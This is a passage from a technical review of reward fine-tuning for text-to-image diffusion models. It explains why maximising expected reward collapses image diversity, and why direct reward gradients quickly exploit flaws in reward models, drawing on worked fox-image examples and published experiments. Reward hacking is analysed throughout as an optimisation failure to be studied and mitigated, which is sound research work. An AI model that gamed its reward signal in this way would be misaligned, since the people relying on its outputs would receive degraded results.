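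| SRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

Flow-GRPO with HPSv2.1 lost three quarters of Flux's style coverage and more than half of its tonal range. Adding CLIP brought the variety of faces back to about Flux's level for both policy-gradient methods, but their style coverage stayed below Flux's.

DivGenBench mostly tests whether a model varies its images when the prompts ask for variety. Only its layout metric comes close to testing whether a model generates different images from the same prompt when the starting noise changes. A model could follow every style keyword and still generate the same image each time for any one prompt.

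Drawing the wrong number of objects can also raise the layout diversity score. The metric divides the overlap of the boxes by the larger of the two images' object counts. If the prompt asks for three sandwiches and the model draws two in one image and five in the next, the mismatch lowers the similarity and raises the diversity score. This could happen in practice, because Chen and colleagues' sample images show DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO drawing the wrong number of objects.

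### Human studies

People can notice damage that no metric was designed to find, such as the loss of realism in Flux after ReFL. They can also confirm that a metric measures something visible. Chen and colleagues asked 20 evaluators to look at 80 sets of DivGenBench images and choose the model that best showed the requested variety. With five models to choose from, an even split would give each 20%. For tone, untuned Flux got 26.7% of the choices, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, the same order as in the table. (The team's own method came first.)

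These studies are usually small. Twenty people judging 80 sets can cast at most 1,600 votes. Jena and colleagues collected a little over 1,500 votes from 36 participants, while HPSv2 was trained on about 500 times as many choices. A few participants cast far more votes than the rest, though giving everyone equal weight barely changed the result. The studies also tend to compare only the models that interest the researchers. Jena's participants chose between images from a DRaFT model and images made with the team's own remedy, so we can't tell from their votes whether either was better than the base model.

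The wording of the question matters at least as much as the number of raters. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 annotations from 20 raters. Before the main study, they tested the question on sets of images whose correct ranking they already knew. When they asked which set was more diverse, raters were right 30.0% of the time with four images per set and 26.7% with eight, no better than guessing. When the question named the attribute to judge, such as the material of a chair, accuracy rose to 82.5% with four images and 53.3% with eight. Having raters first count the distinct kinds in each set raised accuracy with eight images to 77.9%. Chen's evaluators judged identity, style, layout and tone separately, which should make their votes more reliable than those of Jena's participants, who voted on diversity as a whole.

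## Why does maximising expected reward destroy diversity?

DRaFT maximises J(θ), the average score of individual images, so replacing a lower-scoring image with another copy of a higher-scoring one always raises J(θ). Jena and colleagues formalised this as Lemma 1 and concluded that the objective itself causes the collapse.

### The best distribution is a single image

For a fixed prompt, a generator turns random starting noise into images, which defines a probability distribution p over all possible images x. Lemma 1 states that if p can be any distribution, regardless of what a particular network can represent, the expected reward is greatest when p puts all its probability on x\*, the image with the highest reward.

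The proof takes a few lines. Call the highest reward r\*. For every distribution p,

r\* − E_p[r(x)] = Σ p(x) · (r\* − r(x))

No term in the sum is negative, so the expected reward can't exceed r\*. It equals r\* only if every term is zero, which means p(x) = 0 for every image that scores below r\*. If x\* is the only image that scores r\*, it must have probability 1. (Jena and colleagues reach the same result by a longer route, with a Lagrange multiplier.)

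Suppose the prompt is "a fox" and the base model generates four kinds of image. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each kind as a single image.

| Kind of picture | Base probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketch | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Watercolour | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Photograph | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Oil painting | 0.1 | 6.0 |

The base model's average reward is 0.4 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 5.24. The highest possible average is 6.0, and only a model that always draws oil paintings reaches it. Each percentage point of probability moved from photographs to oil paintings raises the average by 0.006, until no photographs remain. The size of the gap doesn't matter. If oil paintings scored 5.41, the model with the highest average would still draw nothing else.

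This happens because the average is linear in the probabilities. Nothing in the objective makes the last photograph more valuable than the first, so a mixture never beats its best ingredient. (A KL penalty for leaving the base model breaks this linearity, and the optimum then keeps some of every kind.)

The lemma applies to each prompt separately. The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the same picture is best for every animal. PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt into account, so for them the lemma predicts twenty identical foxes and twenty identical wolves, but the foxes need not look like the wolves.

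### Ties between images

Lemma 1 applies only when a single image has the highest reward. If several images share the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, as Jena and colleagues note in their proof. Under the JPEG reward, a plain grey picture and a plain white one nearly tie, because both survive compression almost intact and score close to the maximum of zero. A cap on the reward, like the one in LeapAlign, creates exact ties, because every image above the cap gets the same reward.

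Some theoretical work overlooks this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) considers language models that earn the same reward for every correct answer, and states that the optimum puts probability 1 on one answer. Its proof supports only the weaker claim that every mixture of correct answers is optimal, with the distributions that put probability 1 on one answer as the corners of that set.

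With ties, the training algorithm decides where the model ends up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a model that picks from a finite list of outcomes and follows the gradient of its expected reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes as

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

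where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Change the fox example so that photographs also score 6.0. The average is now 5.36, and photographs and oil paintings both have an advantage of 0.64. But the product p·a is 0.128 for photographs and 0.064 for oil paintings, so photographs pull ahead, only because the base model already drew them twice as often. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential. That looks too strong for exact ties, since the average approaches 6.0 as training succeeds and both advantages shrink towards zero.

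Experiments with exact rewards show collapse among equally good outcomes. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a toy grid with four equally good regions, using GRPO, the policy-gradient algorithm behind Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Most of the probability ended up in one region, despite a bonus for exploration. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks that have several correct answers and a program to check them. Before training, one 3-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22. They say the loss is hard to reverse because a solution that has become rare is rarely sampled, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

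All of these experiments used training that makes high-scoring samples more likely. Direct reward gradients instead shift every generated picture in the direction that raises its own score. A picture already at a peak of the reward gets no push, so two equally high peaks could in principle both survive. Lemma 1 permits this, and the feedback loop of Sinha and colleagues doesn't obviously rule it out here. The obstacle is probably that the same weights generate every picture, so an update that improves one also changes the others.

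### Speed and small adapters

The lemma describes an end point, and says nothing about how long a model takes to get there. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, worked out the path for a simple method. In each round the current model generates images, and training then repeats on those images with a weight for each. In the basic version the weight is proportional to the reward. If the model learns each round's weighted mixture perfectly, its distribution after N rounds is proportional to

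p_0(x) · r(x)^N

where p_0 is the base model's distribution. Applied to the original four foxes, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Sketch | Watercolour | Photograph | Oil painting | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.24 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 5.46 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 5.74 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.99 |

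After 10 rounds the pictures are more varied than the base model's, because the reward favours the kind that was rarest. After 50 rounds almost all of them are oil paintings. If oil paintings scored 5.41, they would need nearly 2,900 rounds to outnumber photographs by 99 to 1. Under the lemma, the model collapses in both cases, but the second collapse takes so many rounds that a developer would never see it.

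Fan and colleagues tested the prediction on a small generator of handwritten digits, using a reward based on a classifier's confidence that the digit was even. All five even digits should score about equally well, yet the unregularised model collapsed. The classifier was probably slightly more confident about some even digits than others, and this experiment used an exponential weight that magnifies small differences.

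Real networks also can't reach every distribution. To satisfy the lemma exactly, a generator would have to turn every starting noise into the same image, which a small adapter may not be able to do. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that adapters still lose a great deal of variety. They trained SDXL on PickScore with DRaFT and generated six images for "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". Poses and backgrounds varied in the base model's images but were nearly uniform after training. Fan and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 3 with CLIP similarity as the reward, and every method they ran without a penalty for moving away from the base model produced nearly identical images.

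### Is the reward or the objective to blame?

Clark and colleagues concluded from their collapsed animal images that "reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards," and they hoped that faster fine-tuning would help people find these deficiencies and build better reward models. Jena and colleagues quote this passage and reject it. In their view, maximising expected reward unavoidably causes collapse, whatever the algorithm or reward.

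Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already made the same case for language models. They add that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that wrote only the top-scoring text.

Jena and Korbak make the stronger case about mode collapse. Suppose the rewards in the fox example exactly match the ratings people would give. The optimal model still draws only oil paintings, even though their score of 6.0 is accurate. It could draw sketches as well as oil paintings only if their scores were equal, and even then the objective would allow variety without encouraging it.

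Gaudy images arise only if the reward is flawed, whereas variety is lost even with a perfect reward. Suppose people would rate the oil paintings only 4.5 because the colours are garish, while the reward model still scores them 6.0. Maximising the reward model's score raises it from 5.24 to 6.0, but the average human rating falls from 5.09 to 4.5. The human rating can't fall with a perfect reward, because the optimum is then at least as good, on average, as the base model. Jena and colleagues named their lemma "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it proves that mode collapse is inevitable, not reward hacking.

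The clearest evidence that the objective is to blame comes from changing it while leaving the reward function alone. On the toy grid, Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. The same algorithm then covered all four good regions. In the fox example, the stable mixture under this rule would be 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.28, proportional to the rewards. The rule is harder to apply to pictures because a generator hardly ever produces exactly the same picture twice, so there is no frequency to count. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) pursues the same idea for continuous outcomes.

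The evidence from large image generators is less clear-cut. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, argue that collapse is "not only" caused by imperfect rewards. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on PickScore, the Vendi Score of its images fell from 72.7 to 36.2, and with HPSv2 it fell to 33.8. But both rewards are known to be flawed, so the collapse could be due to those flaws or to maximising expected reward itself.

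Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward model's biases are a main cause of Preference Mode Collapse. Lemma 1 allows a different best image for each prompt, so it doesn't predict the recurring face in their portraits. A reward model that favours one kind of face regardless of the prompt would explain the recurrence, and the weights that all prompts share may add to the effect. Adding CLIP similarity to the reward brought back varied faces even though the objective was still an average of single-image scores, which also suggests that the reward model's biases were a cause.

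Part of the dispute is about what counts as the reward. Clark and colleagues describe a gap between the desired behaviour and what the reward captures. If people want variety, every reward that scores one picture at a time has this gap. Closing it requires a term that depends on several pictures at once or on the whole distribution, because even a more accurate score for single pictures would leave variety out.

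### Dropout in the reward model

Dropout looks like a way out, because the generator never faces exactly the same judge twice. Jena and colleagues show why it can't change the end point. Let u be the random choice of which parts to switch off, and r_u the reward model that remains. The choice doesn't depend on the image, so the two averages can swap places:

E_x E_u[r_u(x)] = E_x[r̃(x)], where r̃(x) = E_u[r_u(x)]

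The quantity r̃ is an ordinary, fixed reward, and Lemma 1 applies to it as before.

Suppose dropout produces two versions of the fox reward, each half the time. The first gives the scores in the original table. The second gives 5.8 to sketches, 5.2 to watercolours, 5.6 to photographs and 4.6 to oil paintings. The average scores, in the same order, are 5.4, 5.2, 5.5 and 5.3, so the best model draws only photographs, even though neither version ranks them first. Dropout changes which style has the highest expected reward, but a mixture of styles still has a lower expected reward than that style alone.

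The same reasoning applies to any randomness that is independent of the image, such as scoring a random crop of each picture, but it does not show whether r̃ is a better reward than the original. Averaging over many copies of a network with different units dropped could smooth out some of its quirks and make the highest-scoring picture less gaudy. It could also slow the collapse, though the aesthetic-predictor run with 95% dropout still ended in near-identical animals.

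## Why do reward gradients find flaws so quickly?

Every method that maximises the average score has the same optimum, so the objective can't be the reason models trained on direct reward gradients go wrong within an hour or two. The speed depends on how much information a gradient gives about the reward model, and the damage depends on which changes to an image raise the score most easily.

### Speed

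Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with the policy-gradient method DDPO on the aesthetic predictor and the 45 animal prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, each of which scores one image. (DDPO's developers re-ran their experiment because their original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug.) DRaFT maximised the same score more than 200 times faster. If that factor refers to queries, DRaFT reached 7.4 after fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates of four images each. A small DRaFT run continues well past that point, to 2,000 updates, but generates only 8,000 images, less than a sixth of what DDPO needed to reach 7.4.

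Prabhudesai and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AlignProp needing 25 times less data than DDPO. On four identical GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. That score was barely above the untuned model's 0.274. After 100 epochs, AlignProp had reached 0.330 and DDPO 0.287.

### What one image teaches

A 512 by 512 image has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 in all. When a reward model scores the image, a policy-gradient method receives one number, the score, while backpropagation calculates how the score would respond to a change in each of the 786,432 values.

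For an "image" of two pixels with reward r = x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient is (1, 2), and backpropagation finds it from one image. A policy-gradient method has to estimate it by adding random noise to the image, say (0.5, −1), observing that the score changes by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and multiplying the noise by that change. This gives (−0.75, 1.5), whose first entry has the wrong sign, though the average of many such estimates approaches (1, 2).

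For a linear reward with weights w over d pixel values, and noise ε of variance 1, the gradient estimate is (w·ε)ε. Its average is the true gradient, w, but its expected squared error is (d + 1)‖w‖². Averaging over N images divides this error by N, so the method needs about d images to bring it down to ‖w‖², the squared size of the gradient. For 786,432 pixel values, that is almost 800,000 images.

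The measured gaps of 25 and 200 are far smaller, partly because Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed image of 16,384 numbers rather than the pixels. DDPO also adds noise at many steps of the chain and learns something from each, and it needs only a useful direction for the shared weights, not an accurate gradient for every pixel. The principle still holds, and Prabhudesai and colleagues say reinforcement learning has high variance because it doesn't use the reward's dense gradient with respect to the image.

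### Adversarial directions

Fast learning would be harmless if the steepest way to raise the score always led to a better picture. A linear reward shows why it often doesn't. Let r = w·x, where x holds the 786,432 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the weights have an average size of 0.0001, ignoring signs. Now raise each value by 2/255 if its weight is positive and lower it by 2/255 if its weight is negative. Every value contributes a small gain, and the total is

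(2/255) × 0.0001 × 786,432 ≈ 0.62

Screens usually show 256 brightness levels per colour, so this change moves each value by two levels, which hardly anyone would see. A gain of 0.62 would be large on the aesthetic predictor's ten-point scale. In *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a full DDPO training run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the aesthetic score by 0.49.

If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the reward typically changes by only about 0.0007. A change of the same size in the direction the reward gradient gives is nearly 900 times as effective (the square root of 786,432 is 887), and random noise almost never finds that direction.

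Real reward models are not linear, but over a small enough change, any differentiable function behaves almost like a linear one, with its gradient in the role of w. This near-linearity is a common explanation for adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a photograph change the predicted label, and Kim and Sim draw the parallel with reward hacking. They also note that steering image diffusion models with the gradient of an ordinary classifier hurt sample quality, and that using a classifier trained to withstand adversarial attacks reduced the problem.

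Reward models usually score a shrunken copy of the picture, which limits how fine an exploitable pattern can be. Wu and colleagues reduced 512-pixel images to 224 pixels, which averages out variation between neighbouring pixels. For the larger images of SDXL, they also shifted the picture by a few random pixels each time, so that the smaller copy kept different pixels. The aesthetic predictor learned from ratings between 1 and 10, yet its average score on 400 benchmark prompts still reached 10.36 after two hours of DRTune training. Wu and colleagues write that an over-optimised model can get a very high aesthetic score while its pictures get worse, and that rewards computed by neural networks are very likely to have this problem.

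### From pixels to weights

An adversarial attack edits the pixels of one image. Reward fine-tuning edits the generator's weights, and this changes what kind of flaw it finds.

Let g_j be the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels of image j, and J_j the derivative of those pixels with respect to the weights. One update on a batch of B images moves the weights by (η/B) Σ_j J_jᵀ g_j. To first order, image i then changes by

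Δx_i = (η/B) Σ_j J_i J_jᵀ g_j

A pixel attack would change image i by ηg_i. When the generator is trained instead, the change to each image combines the gradients of all the images in the batch, each multiplied by a matrix J_i J_jᵀ that keeps only changes the generator can make by adjusting its trainable weights. Clark and colleagues left Stable Diffusion's decoder frozen, so a pixel pattern that the decoder can't produce can't appear, even if the reward model would score it highly.

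The blending favours flaws that many images share. Suppose each image's gradient has a common part, the same for all images, and a private part that points in an unrelated direction for each, and suppose the private part is ten times as long. Over the 8,000 images of a small run, the common parts add up to 8,000 units. The private parts mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 10 × √8,000, or 900 units. The common part wins by a factor of nine, although it was the smaller part of every single gradient. (This treats the filter as the same for every image, which is a simplification.)

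The images probably share a colour cast, a texture or a type of lighting, which are the features that over-trained generators show. These shared features also explain why the HPSv2 style that Clark and colleagues taught a model with 45 animal prompts appeared on other subjects.

The reward also doesn't limit the size of the change. An attacker keeps the change to 2/255 per value so that nobody notices it, but DRaFT takes thousands of small steps, which accumulate until an invisible change becomes a visible style. Clark and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the adapter's weights towards zero and so keeps the model closer to the base model, but it improved results only slightly.

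### Reward sharpness

If reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack, the reward model should be easy to fool at the images where hacking occurs. Kim and Sim measure this with reward sharpness, the average drop in the reward under the worst small change to an image:

S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with the minimum taken over all changes δ shorter than ρ

Here x is a generated image and ρ limits the size of the change. Searching for the worst change would be slow, so they take one step of length ρ directly against the gradient and record the drop in reward. For the linear reward, S = ρ‖w‖. If all the weights have size 0.0001, the change of 2/255 per value has length 6.95, and S is again 0.62, because moving against the gradient lowers the reward as much as following it raises it.

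A linear reward is equally sharp everywhere, but a neural network can be flat around one image and steep around another. Kim and Sim hypothesize that a neural network's scores are most reliable where it is flat. To test this, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked the reward's sharpness during training, along with the images' PickScore and ImageReward scores, which stood in for real human preference. Images tended to score worse on these other models when the reward was sharper, with a correlation of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

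Both correlations are strong. Sharpness shares about 64% of its variation with PickScore and about 45% with ImageReward (the squared correlations). But the measurements come from a training run, and if PickScore falls steadily during training, it will correlate negatively with anything that rises steadily, including the step counter. Sharpness could cause the hacking, or it could be a symptom of training pushing the images into a region unfamiliar to the reward model, where the model is both steep and wrong. The judges are also reward models, and PickScore shares its CLIP backbone with HPSv2, so the weaker correlation with ImageReward may be more reliable.

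Comparing images at a single point in training would remove the effect of time. Changing the sharpness on purpose would be better still, and Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT, attempts this. (SRPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, also alters the reward signal that the generator follows.)

Kim and Sim give an example of a DRaFT-LV run whose other scores fell, but their finished models did better. On the HPSv2 test prompts, their DRaFT-LV model raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 26.87 (in units of 0.01), PickScore from 20.55 to 20.67, and ImageReward from −0.069 to 0.126. On the DrawBench prompts, PickScore fell slightly, from 21.02 to 20.96, but ImageReward rose. ReFL raised HPSv2.1 much more, to 34.95 on the HPSv2 prompts, and its PickScore and ImageReward also rose more. So a large rise in the training reward doesn't by itself mean that the other scores will fall.

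### Which steps the gradient reaches

Most direct-gradient methods train through only the last steps of the sampling chain, which affects what they can change. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched a trained adapter off for ten steps at a time and found that the early steps mainly determined the picture's content and the late steps its fine detail. They argue that backpropagating through a fixed number of final steps biases training towards short-term effects. In their tests, the average HPSv2 score after 100 epochs was 0.291 when they backpropagated through one step, 0.314 through ten, and 0.330 through a random number between 0 and 50.

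When Wu and colleagues gave each method the same computing time instead of the same number of epochs, the ranking of the methods changed. The single-step DRaFT-LV reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.390, ahead of DRaFT with ten steps (0.376) and AlignProp (0.340). DRaFT-LV came close to DRTune (0.406), even though it failed on the symmetry reward, which depends on layout.

This contrast helps explain why the flaws so often concern surface appearance. A gradient from the last step alone can raise a preference score substantially, so the score must respond strongly to colour, texture and detail, whether or not changes to them improve the image. Wu and colleagues also report, from sample images, that models trained on early steps as well often produced better layouts and more natural-looking results.

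Longer backpropagation doesn't solve the problem, though. Full-chain training collapsed Prabhudesai and colleagues' model, and in Clark and colleagues' tests it learned more slowly than truncated training. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's size explodes as K grows, and that beyond about 30 steps the DRaFT-K gradient is almost at right angles to the one from the last step alone. Wu and colleagues observed the explosion from about 15 steps onwards and eliminated it with DRTune's stop-gradient. The explosion probably accounts for part of the slow learning. When Clark and colleagues capped the gradient's size more tightly (gradient clipping), full-chain training improved substantially but still didn't catch up with the single-step version. Whether exploding gradients also caused the sudden collapse remains unclear.

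*DiT-Air* (2025) describes a case with a diffusion transformer, a newer type of generator. The team trained all of its weights on HPSv2 in the style of DRaFT and sent the gradient through 25 of the 50 sampling steps. They used the 2,000 training prompts on which the model scored worst. HPSv2 still gave some poor-quality images very high scores, and the team had to stop training early.

### Leaving the images the base model can make

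Another explanation concerns the generator more than the reward. A pretrained generator produces a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, mostly recognizable pictures. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, treat these pictures as a curved surface (a manifold) inside the space of all images. Fine-tuning should move the generator towards the better parts of this surface. They call it "manifold drift" when training instead moves images off the surface, where pretraining doesn't ensure that they look reasonable.

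The theorem concerns a single training step. When the starting noise is fixed, the finished image depends only on the weights, so a small change to the weights moves the image slightly. If this movement has any component perpendicular to the surface, every sufficiently small step leaves the image off the surface.

For example, suppose the allowed "images" are the points of a circle of radius 1, and the current image is (1, 0). A step of 0.01 along the tangent ends at (1, 0.01), about 0.00005 from the circle. A step of 0.01 outwards ends at (1.01, 0), which is 0.01 from the circle. The gap from the outward step is proportional to the step size, while the gap from the tangent step, which comes from the circle's curvature, is roughly proportional to the square of the step size, so for small steps the curvature can't make up for outward movement.

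The proof works for any loss function, so it covers direct reward gradients. It doesn't show that a given update has a perpendicular component, or how far the image drifts. In the linear example, though, nothing makes the weights w lie along the surface of natural-looking images, so one would expect a perpendicular component.

Han and colleagues define the surface as everything the base model can produce from any starting noise. But a smooth, reversible sampler gives every possible image some probability, however tiny, because its starting noise can take any value. Under this strict definition, no image lies outside the surface, so drifting off it is impossible. The theorem makes more sense for an idealised model, or if the surface includes only images that the base model produces with more than negligible probability.

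Han and colleagues tested the idea on FlowDPO, which doesn't use a reward gradient. It trains the generator on a fixed set of image pairs to get better at reproducing the preferred image in each pair and worse at reproducing the other. In the simplest experiment, points on a hilly surface in three dimensions stood in for images, and two hilltops were preferred. After 10,000 training steps, the strongest version of FlowDPO put 92% of its points in the preferred regions, judged only by horizontal position, but none of its points were still on the surface. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred points put 93.6% in the preferred regions and kept 88.3% of all points on the surface, so a generator can learn a strong preference without most of its points drifting off the surface.

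They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for how accurately the images rendered text. At a guidance strength of 4.5, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70, but GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and HPSv3 from 8.68 to 6.83. At a guidance strength of 2.0, the text score rose from 0.36 to 0.93, GenEval fell less, from 0.53 to 0.49, and HPSv3 rose from 5.38 to 7.18.

These results don't automatically carry over to reward gradients. Han and colleagues think FlowDPO drifts because part of its loss pushes the generator away from rejected images. DRaFT has no such part, and they tested only training from fixed pairs. They observe that when a reward scores only the written text, damage elsewhere in the image is easy to see because the reward doesn't measure it. PickScore scores the whole image, so a generator trained on it can drift unnoticed while its pictures still look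 good. They accept that leaving the surface may help if the base model is weak. Penalties for moving away from the base model, such as those studied in *GARDO*, address drift more directly.

### One reward for every step

Yan and colleagues attribute reward hacking more to how policy-gradient methods distribute credit than to the scarcity of reward signals. The generator makes an image in many steps, but the reward model scores only the finished image, and DDPO and similar methods give every step that same final reward. Yan and colleagues argue that this misassigns credit. Early on, the image is nearly pure noise, so a good final score says little about whether an early step was good. In the middle, the main structure takes shape and the reward is informative. By the end, the structure has settled, and the generator can gain more reward only by amplifying local details.

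They support this with a theorem that uncertainty about the finished image shrinks during generation if the model is perfectly trained. The theorem supports the division into stages but doesn't prove that the repeated reward causes hacking. Their ablation gives mixed support. They replaced the repeated reward with different objectives for the three stages, trained on PickScore, and measured variety with the Inception Score, where higher is better. The score rose from 21.91 with the ordinary method to 23.92. But a version that gave every step the same fixed exploration bonus reached 22.59, so some of the gain comes from the bonus and not from treating the stages differently.

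The diagnosis only partly fits direct gradients. Backpropagation gives each step its own signal, because the derivative at each step accounts for everything that happens afterwards. The point about late steps applies more strongly, since DRaFT-LV takes its gradient only from the last step, where, according to Yan and colleagues, only detail can still be improved.

Some proposed causes are specific to reinforcement learning. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the critic, a second network that estimates the reward during training. Some of the critic's neurons are prone to fitting the earliest training data too closely, so the paper's method periodically resets neurons. DRaFT has no critic, so the critic can't explain reward hacking in general.

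### Are direct gradients worse than reinforcement learning?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesised in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients.

Their evidence comes from a large comparison on Stable Diffusion 2. They trained each method on ImageReward with 1.5 million real user prompts, on 128 GPUs, until the reward stopped rising. They used the DRaFT-LV version of DRaFT. Human raters compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The table gives the scores on held-out prompts from the same source.

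| Method | ImageReward (the training reward) | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank | Hours to converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2, untuned | 0.170 | 5.783 | | |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | 6.9 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 | 33.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | 12.1 |

(Reward-weighted training fine-tunes the model on images from the base model and gives more weight to those with high rewards. A fifth method diverged and came last.)

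DRaFT and the policy-gradient method ended with almost the same training reward, so they offer the closest thing to a comparison at equal reward. DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the base model's while the policy gradient's rose, and people preferred the policy-gradient images. ReFL reached the highest training reward, but its images were over-detailed, with high-frequency noise, and human raters placed it below DRaFT. On a second set of prompts, PartiPrompts, DRaFT's aesthetic score was about the same as the base model's (5.279 against 5.269), but its ImageReward was lower than the policy gradient's (0.632 against 0.731).

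The comparison isn't a clean test of the hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues' loss also includes the original pretraining objective, computed on real images, which they added to prevent over-optimisation. DRaFT's objective has no such term. The real images came from a set of 12 million that the LAION aesthetic predictor had rated above 6. Training on them should raise the aesthetic score, so the score isn't an independent measure here. The human preferences could also reflect this extra term rather than the type of gradient.

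The speed gap was also much smaller than in the earlier experiments. The policy gradient converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, but each policy-gradient step used 2,048 images and took longer, so DRaFT was only about 1.4 times as fast in wall-clock time.

In a human evaluation by Prabhudesai and colleagues, however, people preferred the images from the model trained harder on the reward gradient. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with AlignProp and with DDPO, then asked people which images had better quality and which matched the prompt better, collecting 500 responses to each question. People chose AlignProp's images 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% of the time for prompt match. AlignProp had also reached a much higher reward than DDPO.

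Policy-gradient training also hacks rewards. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with six reinforcement-learning methods and stopped each when its score was near 6.0, up from 5.51. All six ended with HPSv2 scores between 0.261 and 0.279, below the base model's 0.280. DDPO also scored lower on PickScore and ImageReward, and the average visual difference between its images, measured by a network called LPIPS, fell from 0.646 to 0.601. TDPO, the method from *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, lost the most variety, with an LPIPS of 0.517, although its developers had designed it to reduce over-optimisation.

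Zhang and colleagues' own model also lost variety. They measured how evenly people in the generated images were spread over four skin-tone categories, where 0 is an even split and about 0.87 means everyone falls into one category. Training on ImageReward alone raised this number from 0.567 to 0.659, which they call a drastic drop in skin-tone diversity.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that its Janus-Pro model broke down shortly after 1,200 steps when trained on HPS. Part of the reason is that existing reward models often miss structural faults such as extra limbs, and so don't penalise them, whether the generator learns from the reward's gradient or from its score. The paper tested these models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible structural faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about as often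 as chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. ImageReward was the best of the existing models at 133.

Reward-gradient and policy-gradient training probably differ in which flaws they can reach. A policy-gradient method reinforces images that the generator has already produced, so it finds a flaw only if some samples happen to exploit it. Both methods find glossy skin and saturated colours, because these vary a good deal from sample to sample. The pattern of tiny coordinated changes in the linear example would almost never turn up by chance, but a reward gradient leads to it immediately. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would train the same generator on the same reward with each method, use the same penalty or none, stop both at the same score, and have people judge the images.

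## How much do early stopping and adapter scaling recover?

Early stopping and adapter scaling don't change the reward or the training objective. Each produces a weaker version of the fine-tuned model, with somewhat lower reward and less damage. Both take little compute because one training run yields many candidate models for the developer to compare.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Early stopping means using an earlier checkpoint instead of the last. Clark and colleagues hoped that an early checkpoint would generalise better despite its lower training reward.

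The training reward usually keeps rising, so it is little help in choosing a checkpoint. Developers can instead generate images from every checkpoint, score them with a reward model not used in training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

The choice then depends on the held-out reward. In the fox example, repeated reward-weighted training raised the share of oil paintings from 10% to 33% after 10 rounds, 66% after 20 and 99% after 50. The table gives the average score at each checkpoint under three hypothetical held-out rewards, which agree with the training reward about sketches, watercolours and photographs but score oil paintings below the training reward's 6.0.

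| Held-out score for oil paintings | Untuned | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | **5.09** | 4.97 | 4.76 | 4.51 |
| 5.2 | 5.16 | 5.20 | **5.22** | 5.20 |
| 5.5 | 5.19 | 5.30 | 5.42 | **5.50** |

With the first reward, the best choice is not to train at all, and with the third it is to keep training indefinitely. The second reward peaks at 20 rounds, when two thirds of the pictures are already oil paintings. All three rewards score one picture at a time, so none of them penalizes lost variety.

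Real reward models give conflicting results in the same way. In Ba and colleagues' CLIP training run, one checkpoint scored better than the base model on ICT but worse on HP.

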